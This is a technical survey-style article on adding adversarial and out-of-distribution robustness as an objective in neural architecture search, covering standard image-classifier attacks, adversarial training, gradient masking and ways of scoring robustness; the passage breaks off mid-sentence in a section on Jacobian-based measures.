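# Robustness as an Objective in Automated Model Design

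## What are automated model design and robustness?

In automated model design, an algorithm does part of the work of building a machine-learning model. It proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to propose next. It may design training settings, single components or the whole structure of the model. Most research has focused on designing the structure of neural networks, which is called neural architecture search (NAS).

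Automated model design usually scores candidate models by their accuracy on ordinary test data. A model can score very well and still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, or when inputs come from conditions the training data did not cover. Robustness is the ability to keep working under such changes. Some searches therefore score candidates on robustness as well as accuracy.

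### The three parts of an architecture search

A neural network passes its input through a series of simple operations, most of which contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to shift each weight, then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The network's architecture consists of its operations and the connections between them, and it stays fixed during training.

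White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace attempts to automate the choice of architecture back to the late 1980s, though few people took notice until Zoph and Le applied reinforcement learning to it in 2017. They write the problem as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The condition on the right is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that give an architecture $a$ the lowest loss on the training data. The minimisation on the left compares the trained architectures on validation data that was not used in training. Because training is nested inside the search, a naive search needs a full training run for every candidate it scores. Some early searches used thousands of GPU days this way.

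An older survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides every such method into three parts, and later work has kept the division. The search space is the set of architectures that the search may consider. Common search spaces hold from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ candidates. The search strategy decides which candidates to try. It may sample at random, mutate the best candidates found so far, as evolution does, or follow gradients. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) also lists large language models among the strategies. Performance estimation is the method of scoring a candidate. Full training followed by a test gives the most faithful score. Faster methods train for a few rounds and extrapolate, or compute a proxy in seconds from one small batch of data, but they may rank candidates wrongly.

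Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a search space small enough to enumerate, and several robustness studies have since reused it. Every network in it has the same skeleton: an initial convolution (an operation that slides a small filter across the image), three stacks of five cells each, and a classification layer at the end. Only the design of the cell varies, and all the cells in one network share it. A cell is a graph with four nodes in a fixed order. Each node connects to every later one, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 edges. Each edge carries one of five operations:

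- a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged
- "zeroize", which removes the edge

Six choices among five options give $5^6$ = 15,625 cells, many of which are the same network under different labels. For instance, a cell with a single convolution from the first node to the last computes the same thing as a cell that convolves from the first node to the second and then copies the result to the last. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,466 distinct cells after removing such duplicates.

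Dong and Yang trained every cell on three image datasets and published the results as a lookup table. The most important dataset for what follows is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as trucks and birds. An evolutionary search that looks up each candidate's results instead of training it finishes in 0.02 seconds. The best cell reaches 94.37% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 93.97% for ResNet, a standard design by human experts, so searching these cells can gain at most 0.4 percentage points over ResNet.

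### Supernets

Larger search spaces have no such table, so a search needs another way to avoid training every candidate from scratch. A supernet is one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. In a supernet for the NAS-Bench-201 space, each edge of the cell would hold all five operations at once, for a total of 30 per cell. After a single training run, a search can pick one operation per edge, reuse the trained weights, and test the result immediately. This saves training because the supernet grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. A sixth operation would add only six operations to the supernet's cell, but it would raise the number of candidates from 15,625 to $6^6$ = 46,656.

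Weight sharing works only if candidates with shared weights rank in roughly the same order as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite about as many studies against this assumption as for it, and add that it is hard to predict how well it will hold in a given case. Failures can be drastic. When Dong and Yang ran DARTS, a method that tunes the architecture of a supernet by gradient descent, it settled on a cell made only of skip connections, with 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random search with separately trained candidates averaged 93.70%. Dong and Yang suspect that DARTS may have collapsed because its designers chose its settings for another search space.

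### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let $x$ be an image that a classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$. An image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

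$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The classifier now assigns $z$ to a wrong class, the distance between the two images is at most $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, and $z$ is a valid image with every colour value between 0 and 1. A claim of robustness means little without a stated budget, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can fool any model.

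Two budgets are standard for CIFAR-10. Under the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 budget of 0.5 limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly can change each by only about 2.3 of the 255 steps, while one who uses it all on a single value can move that value halfway across the scale. Robustness to one budget therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other.

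*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the success of such small changes to the number of input dimensions. Suppose a simple unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and the attacker pushes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$ even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$, and images have thousands of inputs.

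From this reasoning Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap attack for L-infinity budgets:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the true class. The attacker computes a gradient as in training, but with respect to the image, and changes the image to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so almost every colour value changes by the full budget in one step.

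One step works well only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original image. For L2 budgets, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign of the gradient (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026, *NERO-Net*).

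Overall robust accuracy, one measure of robustness, is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Clean accuracy is the same share for unaltered inputs. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that a better attack would find.

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to tighten that bound without manual tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which is unaffected by multiplying all the scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses only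 the model's scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

### Gradient masking

Many of those inflated numbers are caused by gradient masking, in which a model resists a gradient attack only because its gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and another method will find them.

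In Croce and Hein's tests, one model kept 89.48% accuracy under the PGD version that uses cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 93.52%, but had 0% under the version with the other loss. The cross-entropy version can fail because the loss's gradient shrinks toward zero when the model is almost certain of its answer, and scaling up a model's scores can make it almost certain without changing any of its decisions.

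Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found gradient masking in seven of nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and the seventh in part. They also list signs that a model probably has masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, a larger perturbation budget does not make attacks succeed more often, or an unlimited budget does not make them succeed every time. A model can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

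Some defences mask gradients by design, but Athalye and colleagues stress that others do so by accident. An automated search that scores thousands of candidates with a single gradient attack will give high scores to candidates with masked gradients as well as to robust ones, even if nobody intended the masking.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on unaltered data:

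$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by running PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images.

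Adversarial training makes a network much more robust but also substantially lowers its clean accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, but it was still 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The result has held up well. When Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model from the same work with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 44.04%, three points below the figure published for that model.

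The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, which cut its error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network can overfit to FGSM's narrow set of examples and have no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the digits well under standard training predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD.

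Adversarial training is also slow. With the common choice of seven PGD steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training. Wu and colleagues used about 107,000 GPU hours to adversarially train the 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 cells on three datasets, with three repetitions each. Adding adversarial training to architecture search creates three nested problems, with the architecture outermost, the weights inside it and the perturbation innermost. Many searches instead use standard training and attack the candidates afterwards, which takes less compute but measures robustness after standard training rather than after adversarial training.

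### Out-of-distribution inputs

Difficult inputs can arise without an attacker, such as when a camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or users upload pictures of things the designers never thought of. These inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. Two separate abilities for handling OOD inputs have similar names.

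OOD generalisation is a model's ability to stay accurate on shifted data. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier should still recognise a truck in a blurred photograph. Researchers measure this ability as accuracy on a test set with a known shift. Gambella and colleagues list several such test sets, including CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNetV2, a shifted test set for the large ImageNet collection.

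OOD detection means recognizing unfamiliar kinds of input. If the same classifier receives a picture of a handwritten digit, none of its ten answers is correct, so accuracy is meaningless. The classifier should instead give a warning, usually low confidence. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 50% is chance.

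A model can have either ability without the other. For example, a model that answers every input with 99% confidence may classify blurred trucks well but fail to detect any OOD inputs. White and colleagues describe architecture searches for both goals. One method, NADS, trains a supernet to improve uncertainty estimates and OOD detection. A separate line of work searches for groups of different architectures whose combined predictions are more robust to dataset shift.

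### Scoring candidates on two objectives

Once a search measures both clean and robust accuracy, it has to decide what counts as better. Suppose it has scored five candidates, with these invented results in percent:

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 30 | 62.0 |
| B | 90 | 44 | 67.0 |
| C | 87 | 46 | 66.5 |
| D | 85 | 50 | 67.5 |
| E | 84 | 48 | 66.0 |

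A weighted score combines the two numbers into one, $w \cdot \text{clean} + (1-w) \cdot \text{robust}$, and the search picks the candidate with the highest score. The winner depends on $w$. It is D with equal weights, B at $w = 0.7$, and A at $w = 0.8$. Instead of a sum, Valentim and colleagues use a weighted harmonic mean, which penalizes a candidate for being very weak on one of the two numbers.

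With a minimum requirement, the search maximises one objective among the candidates that score high enough on the other. If robust accuracy must be at least 45%, only C, D and E qualify, and C wins because it has the best clean accuracy. B falls one point short. White and colleagues note that searches often turn such a requirement into a penalty, by subtracting $\lambda$ points from the score for every point of shortfall. A candidate below the minimum can then still win. With $\lambda = 1$, B loses one point and wins with 89. C wins only if $\lambda$ is greater than 3. Gradient-based searches need the penalty to be differentiable, but many quantities of interest are not.

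One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. E drops out because D is better on both objectives. A, B, C and D remain, and a person chooses among them after seeing the trade-off. A minimum requirement can select C, but no weighted sum can, because C beats B only if clean accuracy has a weight below 0.4 and beats D only if that weight is above two thirds. A search that relies on weighted sums will therefore miss candidates like C, whatever weights it uses.

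Finding a whole Pareto front requires a search that keeps many candidates at once, so evolutionary algorithms such as NSGA-II are commonly used. Searches can also combine the approaches. Gambella and colleagues describe searches that look for a Pareto front but set a minimum clean accuracy, which excludes candidates that do well on other objectives but whose predictions are useless. In the example, a minimum of 86% would leave A, B and C.

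## Why add robustness to what the search optimises?

Scoring candidates under attack slows a search, so adding robustness as an objective needs justification. Advocates mainly argue that searches scoring only accuracy may favour architectures that are unusually easy to attack, and that a poor architecture may limit what adversarial training can achieve later.

### Attacks on searched and hand-designed models

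*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence for the first reason. It compares networks from ten search methods with seven hand-designed networks (BiT, DenseNet, DLA, ResNet, ResNext, VGG and WideResNet). Six of the search methods (DARTS, DrNAS, PC-DARTS, PDARTS, SGAS and SNAS) tune the architecture with gradients. AmoebaNet uses evolution, ENAS shares weights among candidates, NASNet searches for cells that transfer between tasks, and Random draws an architecture at random from the search space. Every network received the same 600 rounds of standard training. On CIFAR-10, the searched models reached 96.7% to 97.2% clean accuracy, and the hand-designed ones reached 95.1% to 96.8%.

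Pang and colleagues first ran PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack had to make the model predict a specific wrong class, which was the one it ranked second in the easy version and last in the hard version. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched models on over 90% of images in the easy version and over 75% in the hard one, and succeeded less often against the hand-designed models. An attack that only queries the model and estimates gradients from its outputs showed a similar gap, mainly in the hard version. When any wrong class counted as success, the gap narrowed at larger budgets because success rates approached 100% against both groups.

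The searched models also tended to fail on the same images. With a budget of 4/255, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven of the ten searched models, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the groups differ in size.

Four further attacks mostly pointed the same way:

- **Poisoning.** The attacker corrupts part of the training data, here by giving images random labels. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, the searched models lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. (CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.)
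- **Backdoors.** The attacker alters the model so that any image with a certain small pattern gets a chosen class. On CIFAR-10 this worked almost every time on most searched models and cost them less than three points of clean accuracy.
- **Functionality stealing, or model extraction.** The attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. A DenseNet copy came closer to the searched models DARTS and ENAS (cross-entropy of 1.115 and 1.050, where lower is closer) than to ResNet and DenseNet (1.509 and 1.245). With a ResNet copy, all four results fell between 1.259 and 1.288, so there was hardly any gap.
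- **Membership inference.** The attacker guesses whether an image was in the training data, here from the predicted labels alone. On CIFAR-100 the attack's average score was more than 0.05 higher for the searched models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On a small version of ImageNet, the hand-designed models seemed more vulnerable.

The Random model was less vulnerable than the other nine in the backdoor and membership tests. It uses the same building blocks, so Pang and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from the kinds of designs the searches select.

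### From fast convergence to vulnerability

Their explanation starts with the shortcuts that searches use to avoid fully training every candidate. DARTS, for example, trains the weights for only one step before each architecture update. Candidates that learn quickly therefore score well, even if slower ones would eventually catch up.

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) had already reported this preference. Popular cells found by search are wide and shallow, meaning that most of their nodes connect directly to the cell's inputs. Shu and colleagues randomly rewired these cells and trained the resulting variants. The original cells learned faster and more steadily than the deeper, narrower variants, but were not necessarily more accurate. Swapping the operations while keeping the connections made almost no difference to how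 fast the cells learned.

A standard bound on gradient descent shows which properties matter. With $N$ training steps at a constant learning rate $\gamma$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(w)\|^2\big] \leq \frac{2\,(L(w_0) - L^*)}{N\gamma} + K\sigma^2\gamma.$$

The left side measures how far training is from a point where the loss stops falling. On the right, $L(w_0)$ is the initial loss and $L^*$ the lowest possible one. The constant $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, so a small $K$ means a smooth loss. The gradient variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradient differs between batches of data. Training converges faster when $K$ and $\sigma^2$ are both small. The bound also requires $\gamma < 1/K$, so a smoother loss allows a higher learning rate. When Shu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, one of the rewired DARTS cells failed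 to learn at all.

Pang and colleagues found both properties in their searched models. Before training, the gradient variance was more than 100 times lower than in the hand-designed models, and plots of the loss looked flatter for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. They argue that the same properties help attackers. PGD follows the gradient, which stays useful over several steps if it changes slowly. A model that fits data easily also fits poisoned data easily, and a simple loss surface is easier to copy from a limited number of queries.

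The argument is weakest where it moves from weights to inputs. Fast training requires a loss that is smooth in the weights, while PGD changes the input. Pang and colleagues connect the two with a theorem, but its proof contains an error. They assume that the squared weights in each row of the first layer add up to 1, then claim that the sum of the absolute weights is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, although that sum can never be less than 1. Their remaining evidence is a set of plots of the loss around sampled images, which do look smoother for the searched models.

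### Does a smooth loss help the attacker?

Even a loss that is smooth in the input need not be easy to attack. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where the gradient $g$ gives the slope and the matrix $H$ gives the curvature. Take a single input and a budget of 0.1. With slope 2 and no curvature, the attacker can raise the loss by 0.2. With slope 0.2 and curvature 10, the increase is only 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The first loss is perfectly smooth and yet more vulnerable, like the linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues described. But if the slope stays at 0.2 and the curvature disappears, the increase falls to 0.02. Smoothness therefore favours the defender when the slope is equal.

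*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) bases its search on this second effect. The search penalises candidates whose loss is sharply curved around the input, which is nearly the opposite of what would follow from Pang and colleagues' explanation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 50.05% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The same experiments included models from searches for accuracy alone, and these did not look especially vulnerable to attack. After adversarial training, PDARTS reached 48.52% and DARTS 46.79%, compared with 47.46% for DenseNet-121 and 43.22% for ResNet-18. After standard training, under the much weaker FGSM attack, PDARTS reached 54.51% and DARTS 50.56%, compared with 45.51% for DenseNet-121 and 50.71% for ResNet-18. Mok and colleagues conclude that architectures from the DARTS search space are generally more robust than hand-designed ones, and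 they found no clear relationship between robustness and the width or depth of the cells.

Gradient masking could account for part of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues' main PGD attack used only three steps in its easy version and seven in its hard one, with five random starts, and they did not run AutoAttack. If the hand-designed models have rougher losses, such a short attack may miss adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. The query-based attack does not rule out masking, because it also relies on gradients, which it estimates. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis et al., 2022) studied defences that resist attacks by making the loss noisy. For contrast, it plotted nine of the best models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, as examples of strong defences with smooth losses.

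Comparisons of training methods give no consistent answer either. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares standard and adversarial training on the same ResNet architecture. It reports that the losses were similar as the weights varied, but that adversarial training made the loss much flatter as the input varied. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019), standard training produced the smoothest loss, and training on FGSM examples produced the roughest.

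Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on the dispute only indirectly. Valentim and colleagues start their own search from the premise that evolved networks are fragile. *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model* (2025) describes a test in which two networks from an ordinary search were less robust than one chosen for robustness. But the test involved no attacker, and it defined robustness as a stable loss across 50 separately trained copies.

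### Protection against one attack can weaken another

Pang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. One was adversarial training after the search, which had mixed results. DARTS became about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed models, but others, such as DrNAS, were less accurate and less robust.

The other remedy was to change the architecture. A search can favour deeper cells by training candidates for longer before scoring them, for example with five steps instead of one, and it can avoid skip connections by reducing their weight in the supernet. Pang and colleagues tested the effect on variants of the DARTS cell, replacing skip connections with 3×3 convolutions. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

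| Cell | Evasion success, easy | Evasion success, hard | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to backdoor | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7% | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6% | 0.527 |

Even with both changes, almost two thirds of the hard evasion attacks succeeded. Deeper cells also made the model considerably harder to extract, and removing skip connections added a little more protection. But both changes, especially the added depth, seemed to make the model more vulnerable to poisoning. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell has more trouble fitting the poisoned data but also the clean data, so its accuracy drops further.

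Resistance to membership inference may also conflict with robustness to adversarial examples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, analysed 2,678 of the most accurate architectures in a large benchmark built on the DARTS search space. In the cells that shrink the image, average pooling was 175% more frequent among the architectures that leaked least about their training data than among those that leaked most. Those that leaked most used more convolutions. Mok and colleagues found roughly the reverse pattern in architectures robust to adversarial examples, which had more convolutions and fewer pooling operations and skip connections. No one has shown that the two goals conflict in a single set of models, but a search that scores only robustness to adversarial examples could plausibly choose architectures that leak more.

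Huang and colleagues also dispute the original membership result. They tested ten searched and ten hand-designed architectures on four datasets, with five levels of attacker knowledge, and found that the searched ones were usually more robust. In one CIFAR-10 setting, nine of the ten searched architectures beat every hand-designed one. They trace the disagreement to Pang and colleagues' code, which picked an unrepresentative sample of images that the model classified with very high confidence.

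Membership inference works best on models that overfit. Going by the reported accuracies, five of the searched models in the comparison had fitted only about 66% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, while the hand-designed models had fitted practically all of them. Some of the searched models' advantage against membership inference may therefore come from incomplete training.

Researchers searching for robust models have mostly ignored these other attacks. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) notes that all the robust search methods it covers were evaluated only on adversarial examples given to a finished model.

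### The architecture as a limit on adversarial training

The second reason for the extra objective applies even if searched models are not unusually weak. Adversarial training adjusts only the weights, so every architecture has a lowest adversarial loss that no amount of training can beat. A different architecture may have a lower limit. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) make this argument for their own search in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*. The argument is stronger the more achievable robustness varies among architectures that people might realistically use. The failure of Mądry and colleagues' small networks shows that the limit can matter, but it is little evidence about networks of ordinary size.

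In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much robustness varies between architectures. They adversarially trained a supernet on CIFAR-10, sampled 1,000 architectures from it, trained each for three more rounds, and attacked them with PGD. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, but many architectures fell far below that. They then took the 300 most and 300 least robust architectures and fitted a linear classifier to tell them apart from their connections alone. It classified 98.7% of them correctly, though they were the same architectures it was fitted on. In the classifier, almost every additional connection counted towards robustness.

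Size explains some of this pattern, since extra convolutions also add weights. Guo and colleagues therefore compared architectures with similar numbers of convolutions. Small and medium networks were more robust when more of their convolutions lay between neighbouring nodes rather than on connections that skipped a node. In large networks the effect was not obvious. Three rounds of training may also be too few for some architectures, so some of the variation in robustness could reflect slow learning rather than a limit of the architecture.

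### The case for leaving robustness to training

Training affects robustness much more than the choice among reasonable architectures does. Valentim and colleagues expect strong attacks to reduce the accuracy of almost any network with standard training to near zero. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training brought nearly all the networks to between 43% and 53% accuracy under AutoAttack. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore do better to spend it on longer adversarial training, a larger network or more data.

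Clean accuracy may also be a good enough guide to robustness. In the same comparison, a search for accuracy alone produced PDARTS, which had 48.52% robust accuracy. Two searches designed for robustness, RobNet and RACL, produced networks with 48.56% and 48.59%, and a third, DSRNA, reached only 44.87%. Ou and colleagues' own network had the highest robust accuracy, 52.66%, but it needs more than twice as much computation per image as PDARTS.

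Optimising for robustness can do harm if robustness is measured poorly. A network from ABanditNAS, a search for robust networks, kept 81.31% accuracy under FGSM but only 16.03% under AutoAttack, far below the networks from searches that ignored robustness. A drop this large is typical of gradient masking.

The strongest argument for adding robustness is that it is a different goal from accuracy, and a search cannot balance the two if it measures only one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this argument to justify multi-objective search in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, without claiming that searched models are especially vulnerable. Ou and colleagues, for example, found that their network and DARTS had almost the same clean accuracy after adversarial training (85.92% and 85.17%), but differed by nearly six points in robust accuracy.

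## Which measures of robustness can a search use?

A search that balances accuracy against robustness has to compute a robustness score for every candidate. The score can come from attacks, from properties of the network such as its gradients, or from tests on shifted data. Almost every such measure can give a good score to a candidate that is not robust, and a search that tries thousands of candidates has many chances to find such a candidate.

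An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. No attack can change its answer, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, no better than guessing, because the test set has ten equally common classes. The NAS-Bench-201 search space includes such a classifier, built from a cell in which all six edges are "zeroize". That cell outputs only zeros, so later layers receive no information about the image, and the network always gives the same answer.

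### Accuracy under attack

Suppose a model classifies $N_c$ of $N$ test images correctly, and $N_r$ of those stay correct under an attack. Then

$$\text{clean} = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{conditional} = \frac{N_r}{N_c}, \qquad \text{overall} = \frac{N_r}{N} = \text{clean} \times \text{conditional}.$$

If a model classifies 80% of clean test examples correctly and 50% of those stay correct under attack, its conditional robust accuracy is 50% and its overall robust accuracy is 40%. Papers do not always make clear which they report, because "adversarial accuracy" is used for both. Valentim and colleagues use the term for the conditional version, while Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, use it for accuracy when the whole test set is attacked.

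The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A second model with 50% clean accuracy and 70% conditional robust accuracy beats the first on the conditional measure but loses on the overall measure, where it scores 35%. The constant classifier scores 100% on the conditional measure and 10% on the overall one. In preliminary experiments, Valentim and colleagues found that their search sometimes converged on networks that gave nearly every image the same class. They now penalise any candidate that assigns more than 90% of the images to one of ten classes, and they skip the attack on it. A network that divides its answers evenly between two classes would still pass this filter, although its clean accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

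The amount of computation needed depends on the attack. FGSM needs one gradient per image. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 networks with Square Attack, 40-step PGD and 100-step APGD (the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack).

Attacks that take little compute can rank candidates in the wrong order. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested networks with standard training at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under single-step FGSM, DARTS was more accurate than the hand-designed DenseNet-169, at 58.53% against 53.53%. The order reversed under ten-step PGD, with DenseNet-169 at 26.21% and DARTS at 7.09%.

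A very strong attack can also be a poor choice. Valentim and colleagues use FGSM because they expect stronger attacks to reduce accuracy to near zero, which would leave the search no basis for choosing between candidates. A smaller perturbation budget can also keep the differences between candidates measurable. At 1/255, the best network in Jung and colleagues' data still had 54.02% accuracy under APGD. They found that rankings agree better between different budgets of one attack than between different attacks, which is a reason to prefer a strong attack with a small budget over a weak attack with a large one.

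Gradient masking is also hard to rule out. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), researchers who suspect masking usually have to design a stronger attack for that specific network, which takes time, and how to do it is often not obvious. Nobody can do this for every candidate in a search. Adding an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, catches some cases automatically.

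Some searches, including R-NAS and RoCo-NAS, avoid attacking the candidates at all. They attack a different model $g$ once, store the altered images, and test every candidate $f$ on them:

$$\text{accuracy on stored examples} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta_i^{g}) = y_i\big].$$

Here $\delta_i^{g}$ is the change that fooled $g$ on image $i$. The test takes as little compute as measuring clean accuracy. But it only measures whether adversarial examples for $g$ also fool $f$, and a candidate can do well just by making different mistakes from $g$. Devaguptapu and colleagues and Valentim and colleagues reject the measure for similar reasons.

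### Combined scores and minimum accuracy

Devaguptapu and colleagues proposed the harmonic robustness score (HRS), the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$:

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{2CA}{C + A}, \qquad \text{HRS}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,CA}{\beta^2 C + A}.$$

In the weighted version, a larger $\beta$ gives robust accuracy more weight. (Valentim and colleagues' fitness function has $\beta^2$ on the other term, so there a larger $\beta$ favours clean accuracy.)

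A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. A fragile model with 95% clean accuracy and 5% conditional robust accuracy has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 9.5%. The constant classifier, with 10% and 100%, has an ordinary average of 55% and a harmonic mean of 18.2%. The constant classifier scores higher on both measures, and switching to the harmonic mean lowers its score by less than the fragile model's.

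Using overall robust accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the constant classifier then has 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy, which gives it an HRS of 10. In Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which use PGD, DenseNet-169 scored 41.06 and DARTS 13.21, but ProxylessNAS, a searched network with 97.92% clean accuracy, scored only 6.23. A search that maximised HRS would prefer the constant classifier to ProxylessNAS, because an attacker can make a fragile network wrong on nearly every image, while the constant classifier is still right on one in ten. A combined score therefore protects a search from choosing a constant classifier only if good candidates stay well above chance under the attack.

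A minimum clean accuracy is more dependable, since any minimum above 10% excludes the constant classifier. Without one, a Pareto search on conditional robust accuracy keeps the constant classifier on the front unless a more accurate candidate also scores 100% on that measure. In their general formulation of robust search, Gambella and colleagues add a second minimum, for accuracy under a specified type and strength of perturbation.

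### Slope and curvature

Measures without an attack try to capture how sensitive a network is to its input. The simplest uses the Jacobian, the matrix of all gradients of the class scores with respect to the input, with entries $J_{k,i} = \partial f_k / \partial x_i$. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Its Frobenius norm combines them into one number:

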